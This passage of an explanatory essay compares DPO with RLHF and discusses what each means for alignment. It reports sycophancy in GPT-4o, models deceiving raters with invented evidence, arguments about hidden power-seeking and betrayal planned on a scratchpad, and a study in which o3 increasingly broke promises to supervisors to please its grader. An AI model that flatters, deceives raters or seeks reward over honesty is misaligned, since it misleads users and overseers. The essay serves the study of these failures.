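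Byrnes's example of sycophancy is GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025 and began to roll back the update three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training as supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and does not mention DPO. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

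The episode therefore supports Byrnes's point about approval, but it isn't evidence about DPO specifically. It also complicates the point slightly, because one reward signal was restraining the sycophancy that another encouraged. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* provides some experimental support for his view, reporting that optimising for users' ratings reliably produced manipulation and deception in simulated conversations.

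The case also fits the objective-mismatch argument. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway.

### Does preference training reward hidden power-seeking?

In 2024 the pseudonymous LessWrong writer tailcalled argued that DPO and PPO-based RLHF encourage sycophancy but not the much worse failure that many safety researchers fear most, in which a capable system conceals its aims while it gains power. This is one of the few safety arguments that discuss DPO by name, although it treats the two methods alike.

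The argument starts with raters, who judge an answer by what they expect would happen if someone acted on it. They don't carry out a complicated plan they can't understand and then grade the results. Training therefore favours answers that look better than they are, such as unprofitable financial advice that sounds profitable. But the deception only has to last until the rater makes a choice, even if it would be exposed once someone acted on the answer.

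Hidden power-seeking would take a long, intricate strategy, which a model is very unlikely to find by chance, so training would have to reward partial progress towards it. According to tailcalled, that requires raters to recognise what the model is doing and see that it is getting better at it, but raters who recognise a bid for power won't reward it.

Evidence supports the first half of the argument. *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) that gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence that sounded logical, although nobody had trained them to mislead. The second half is harder to test, and the replies to tailcalled are mostly about it.

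One commenter objected that training reinforces whatever internal algorithms produced a behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself, and that these algorithms may do other things in other situations. The commenter cited research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, so preference training could strengthen a deceptive tendency that raters never saw. In response, tailcalled conceded that RLHF doesn't reliably remove power-seeking that arose in some other way, and defended only the claim that RLHF doesn't favour power-seeking.

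That concession separates outer alignment from the question of what goals a model forms. Suppose one model's goal is to help people, and another's is to pass its training so that it can pursue something else later. If both assign the same probabilities to every answer in the preference data, their DPO loss is identical, even with perfect labels. The same goes for the scores that PPO uses. Byrnes's classification also leaves this question aside because it covers behaviour and not any motives behind it.

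Another reply accepted the argument for a system that writes one word after another, but not for every system that might receive the same ratings. The commenter imagined an AI that brainstorms for six hours on a hidden scratchpad, with a copy of the internet, before it writes a message. Such a system might plan a betrayal and succeed on the first attempt, so raters would have had no earlier, clumsier attempts to reject, and training would not have had to build up the strategy in visible steps. This outcome seemed less likely to tailcalled, because raters' mistakes are regular enough that a model could learn many simpler ways to exploit them without learning to seek power in general.

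A third objection was that developers will eventually need to train on outputs too complex for people to evaluate, and will then reward results in a simulation instead. tailcalled agreed, and concluded that nobody should extrapolate from current methods. Part of that shift has already happened. When training ends with RLVR, the model is rewarded for any output that passes a test suite, whether or not a person would have approved of the method, so the argument about human raters no longer applies to the last stage.

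## DPO as a move from reward models to fixed preference data

RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, but only RLHF uses a reward model to score the new answers that the policy generates during training. Those scores may be wrong, but they cover even kinds of answer that no rater saw. DPO's only training signal comes from the preference pairs, so if the policy develops a bad behaviour that appears in none of them, nothing in training directly penalises it.

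### Losing a separate reward model

Developers can also examine and change a reward model. They can check it against held-out comparisons before it affects the policy, or adjust its scores, as Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy penalty would require. In December 2023, Lambert asked in Interconnects whether keeping the two stages separate was important for stable RLHF at large scale, as he had gathered from many conversations that the leading labs did. He also asked whether DPO could use scores that don't start out as comparisons, such as the result of running a program. If it couldn't, he thought, developers would always need some form of reinforcement learning. Nvidia's correctness labels for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni are a partial workaround.

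Some people who follow alignment research first saw DPO's lack of a reward model as an advantage. An early post on the forum LessWrong described DPO as a step towards finer control than RLHF allows, because it removes the possibility that the reward model underfits people's preferences. A commenter thought underfitting probably explained a lot in the small models of the original experiments, but asked why anyone would expect it in larger ones. The reply was that bigger reward models still beat smaller ones in Gao and colleagues' work, so even the largest might have room to improve, though DPO might not scale any better.

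The hope rests on two assumptions. The first is that fitting the labels more closely is desirable. Azar and colleagues' analysis of unanimous choices gives a reason to doubt this, because an underfitted reward model helps keep the policy near the reference model. The second is that a policy can fit preferences at least as well as a separate reward model can, but later experiments mostly showed the opposite.

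### How well the implicit reward generalises

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so only the way of computing the score differed. An explicit reward model applies one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model computes the score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words and word fragments the model writes one at a time.

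In one experiment, the prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit rewards were usually higher for disagreement when the wording was unfamiliar.

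The likely cause is that tokens compete for probability. A policy that becomes more likely to begin an answer with "Yes" has to become less likely to begin it with some other word, which may well be "Certainly". Raising the implicit reward of one answer can therefore lower the reward of another that means the same thing. An explicit reward model has less of this problem because a paraphrase usually has a similar internal representation to the original and so gets a similar score.

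That experiment is an extreme case, with only four answers on each side. Razin and colleagues also trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr. Explicit rewards were again more accurate when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, and they did better on ordinary test answers too. But on mathematics and code, which were new to both, implicit rewards did as well or better. The weakness of implicit rewards seems to be specific to wording. That still matters for safety training, because developers want a model to reject a harmful idea however someone phrases it.

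### Training on fresh answers

DPO's loss doesn't require a fixed dataset. A developer can let the policy write new answers, use a reward model to pick the better ones, and apply the same loss to the resulting pairs. This makes DPO an online method, but it brings back much of the work that DPO was supposed to remove. It also lets researchers isolate the effect of where the answers come from, because they can change the source while keeping the loss the same.

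In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at Google DeepMind with IPO, Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human raters. This "golden" model, with 11 billion parameters, relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. The team trained the offline policies directly on those labels. For the online policies, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge the policies' new answers. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

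Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at any distance from the reference model. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Win rates eventually fell under both methods, so training on fresh answers doesn't prevent over-optimization. The comparison, if anything, favored offline training, since the team tried many settings for it and only one group for online training.

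Both methods started from the same labels, so Tang and colleagues looked for the source of the gap. To test whether online training does better because it covers a wider variety of answers, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy did little better than an ordinary offline one, except on the chatbot data, where it came much closer to the online result. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. The timing seems to matter because the policy trains on each pair while it still resembles what the policy would write.

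Better-written answers didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When both answers in each pair came from policies that had finished online training, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Larger policies didn't close the gap. Data that resembled the starting policy's own answers did help, so collecting such data may help developers who want to stay offline. Tang and colleagues caution that they didn't test state-of-the-art models, and their judge was simulated.

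### Better at ranking, worse at writing

The offline policies did learn the ranking task they were trained on. By the end of training, they ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies scored below 50% despite writing better answers. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relationship with win rate.

The two can diverge because the DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the earlier worked example, with beta at 0.1 and both log-probabilities starting at −42, suppose training lowers the chosen answer to −44 and the rejected one to −49. The loss is 0.474, the same as when the chosen answer rose to −40. But the policy is now about 7 times less likely to give the chosen answer and about 1,100 times less likely to give the rejected one. Because probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability has gone to answers outside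 the pair, which have no term in this pair's loss.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the dataset's chosen answers became less likely under every method, most clearly under offline training. They note that the size of the effect depends on the dataset and that other researchers have seen milder cases. The drop isn't always harmful, since a policy that has found a better answer should give the chosen one less often. An online method at least scores whatever the policy writes instead.

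The risk is easiest to see with refusals. If both answers in a pair refuse a dangerous request and the politer one is the chosen answer, training could reduce the loss by making both refusals less likely, as long as the ruder one's probability falls further. Some of the lost probability could then go to an answer that complies with the request, and a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't notice.

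### Why a reward model helps

In theory, training a separate reward model first shouldn't help, since it adds no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline methods reach the same solution under idealised assumptions, chiefly that reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards.

Using a separate reward model still helped when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared offline and online DPO, with the same loss and settings for both. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new preference pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers varied the amount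 of preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues cite several other comparisons with the same outcome, including Xu and colleagues' (2024) comparison of offline DPO with PPO. Xu's team suggested that offline methods face a harder optimization problem. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gap, because they found one even when online and offline training used the same optimizer. They also nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, which should have helped if extra samples made the search easier, but saw almost no improvement.

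Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler skill from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some fairly simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In a test with two-word summaries, it added about one point at most. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L practically requires memorising the human summaries, and anyone who had done so could write the answer straight away.

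Razin and colleagues dispute a related claim, that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, though the model couldn't produce a single correct route. They attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to sensitivity to wording. This might also explain the ROUGE-L result, since that reward measures exact wording. Both accounts may be partly right, and on either one, offline DPO loses something useful when it drops the reward model.

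### Is DPO reinforcement learning?

Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024), disagreed about, among other things, how far DPO's record should reassure anyone about more autonomous systems. Turner attacked a claim in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal. He replied that reward in modern methods controls how strongly each example changes the network, and that the trained system need not pursue it. He thought it implausible that larger networks with "light RLHF" would produce a schemer, meaning an AI that hides its aims while it plans to gain power. He explicitly excluded systems that developers train to be agentic and autonomous.

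One commenter accused Turner of assuming that all future AI would be something like GPT plus DPO. The commenter saw DPO as closer to low-bandwidth supervised learning, because picking one of two answers gives the network about one bit of information, far less than writing an example answer does. Bostrom was worried about systems that act in the world on their own and collect reward from the results, and good experiences with DPO are weak evidence about those systems.

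Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on how the term is defined. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO solves the RLHF objective without a reinforcement learning optimizer, and ICLR Blogposts calls it pure supervised learning. But Lambert also remarked in Interconnects that RLHF is further from traditional reinforcement learning than DPO is from RLHF. If so, the commenter's warning also applies to the record of classic RLHF.

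Another commenter replied that the important divide is between online and offline training. The commenter argued that online methods are less stable and account for most of the famous cases of reward hacking, such as the boat in the game CoastRunners that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. Offline training is surprisingly robust to badly specified rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that on many benchmark datasets offline methods could learn safe, competent behaviour even when the reward was zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward.

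A sceptic replied that this robustness has a drawback. The algorithms are pessimistic about actions that don't appear in the data, so they stay close to recorded behaviour. People want AI to do new things, so the methods that build new capabilities probably won't have this protection. A defender pointed out that simulated robots in the study learned to hop continuously, although many of the demonstrations ended in a fall. The sceptic called this very slight generalization, far short of the many new abilities that worry people about AI.

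Applying the result to DPO is also a problem, because DPO isn't pessimistic about answers missing from its dataset. Its loss leaves them largely unconstrained. DPO isn't robust to reversed labels either. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair makes the same loss train the policy towards the answers that raters disliked, so training offline doesn't by itself protect a model from a wrong objective. Purely random labels would do less damage, since the best fit to them is a margin of zero, which leaves the policy where it started.

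### Reward-seeking in reasoning models

Turner's argument concerned light RLHF. One commenter who used the term said that a single round of DPO on fewer than 100,000 examples surely counted as light, but was already unsure in 2024 whether the training of GPT-4 or Claude 3 did. Developers have since returned to heavier reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, both learned from outputs they generated during training.

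Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what such training did to o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs by training copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and in the other they reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate behavior they had read about.

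Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this for an early and a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning, and measured how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also tested harmless coding-style habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the researchers compared an open OpenAI model with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's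 preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

Turner wrote in 2024 that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks reward. The late o3 model comes close to being such a system, at least on these tasks, and it often makes the choice explicit in its written reasoning. This doesn't cleanly refute Turner's claim, because Turner had set aside agentic training and the o3 versions in the study had no safety training. The measurements also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to something else. Still, they support the commenter's warning against generalising from DPO, because a different kind of training produced a tendency that DPO's record gave little reason to expect.

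The results are less informative about whether online training is the cause. They compare earlier and later stages of one online run, in which the automatic graders, the coding tasks and the amount of training could all have contributed. A fixed dataset plausibly gives a model fewer chances to learn about its grader, because the model never gets a score for something it tried. But Højmark and colleagues tested only coding, and they suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation. A DPO-trained assistant could likewise seem indifferent to graders when it writes code and still have learned the preferences of the people or the GPT-4 model that labelled its data.
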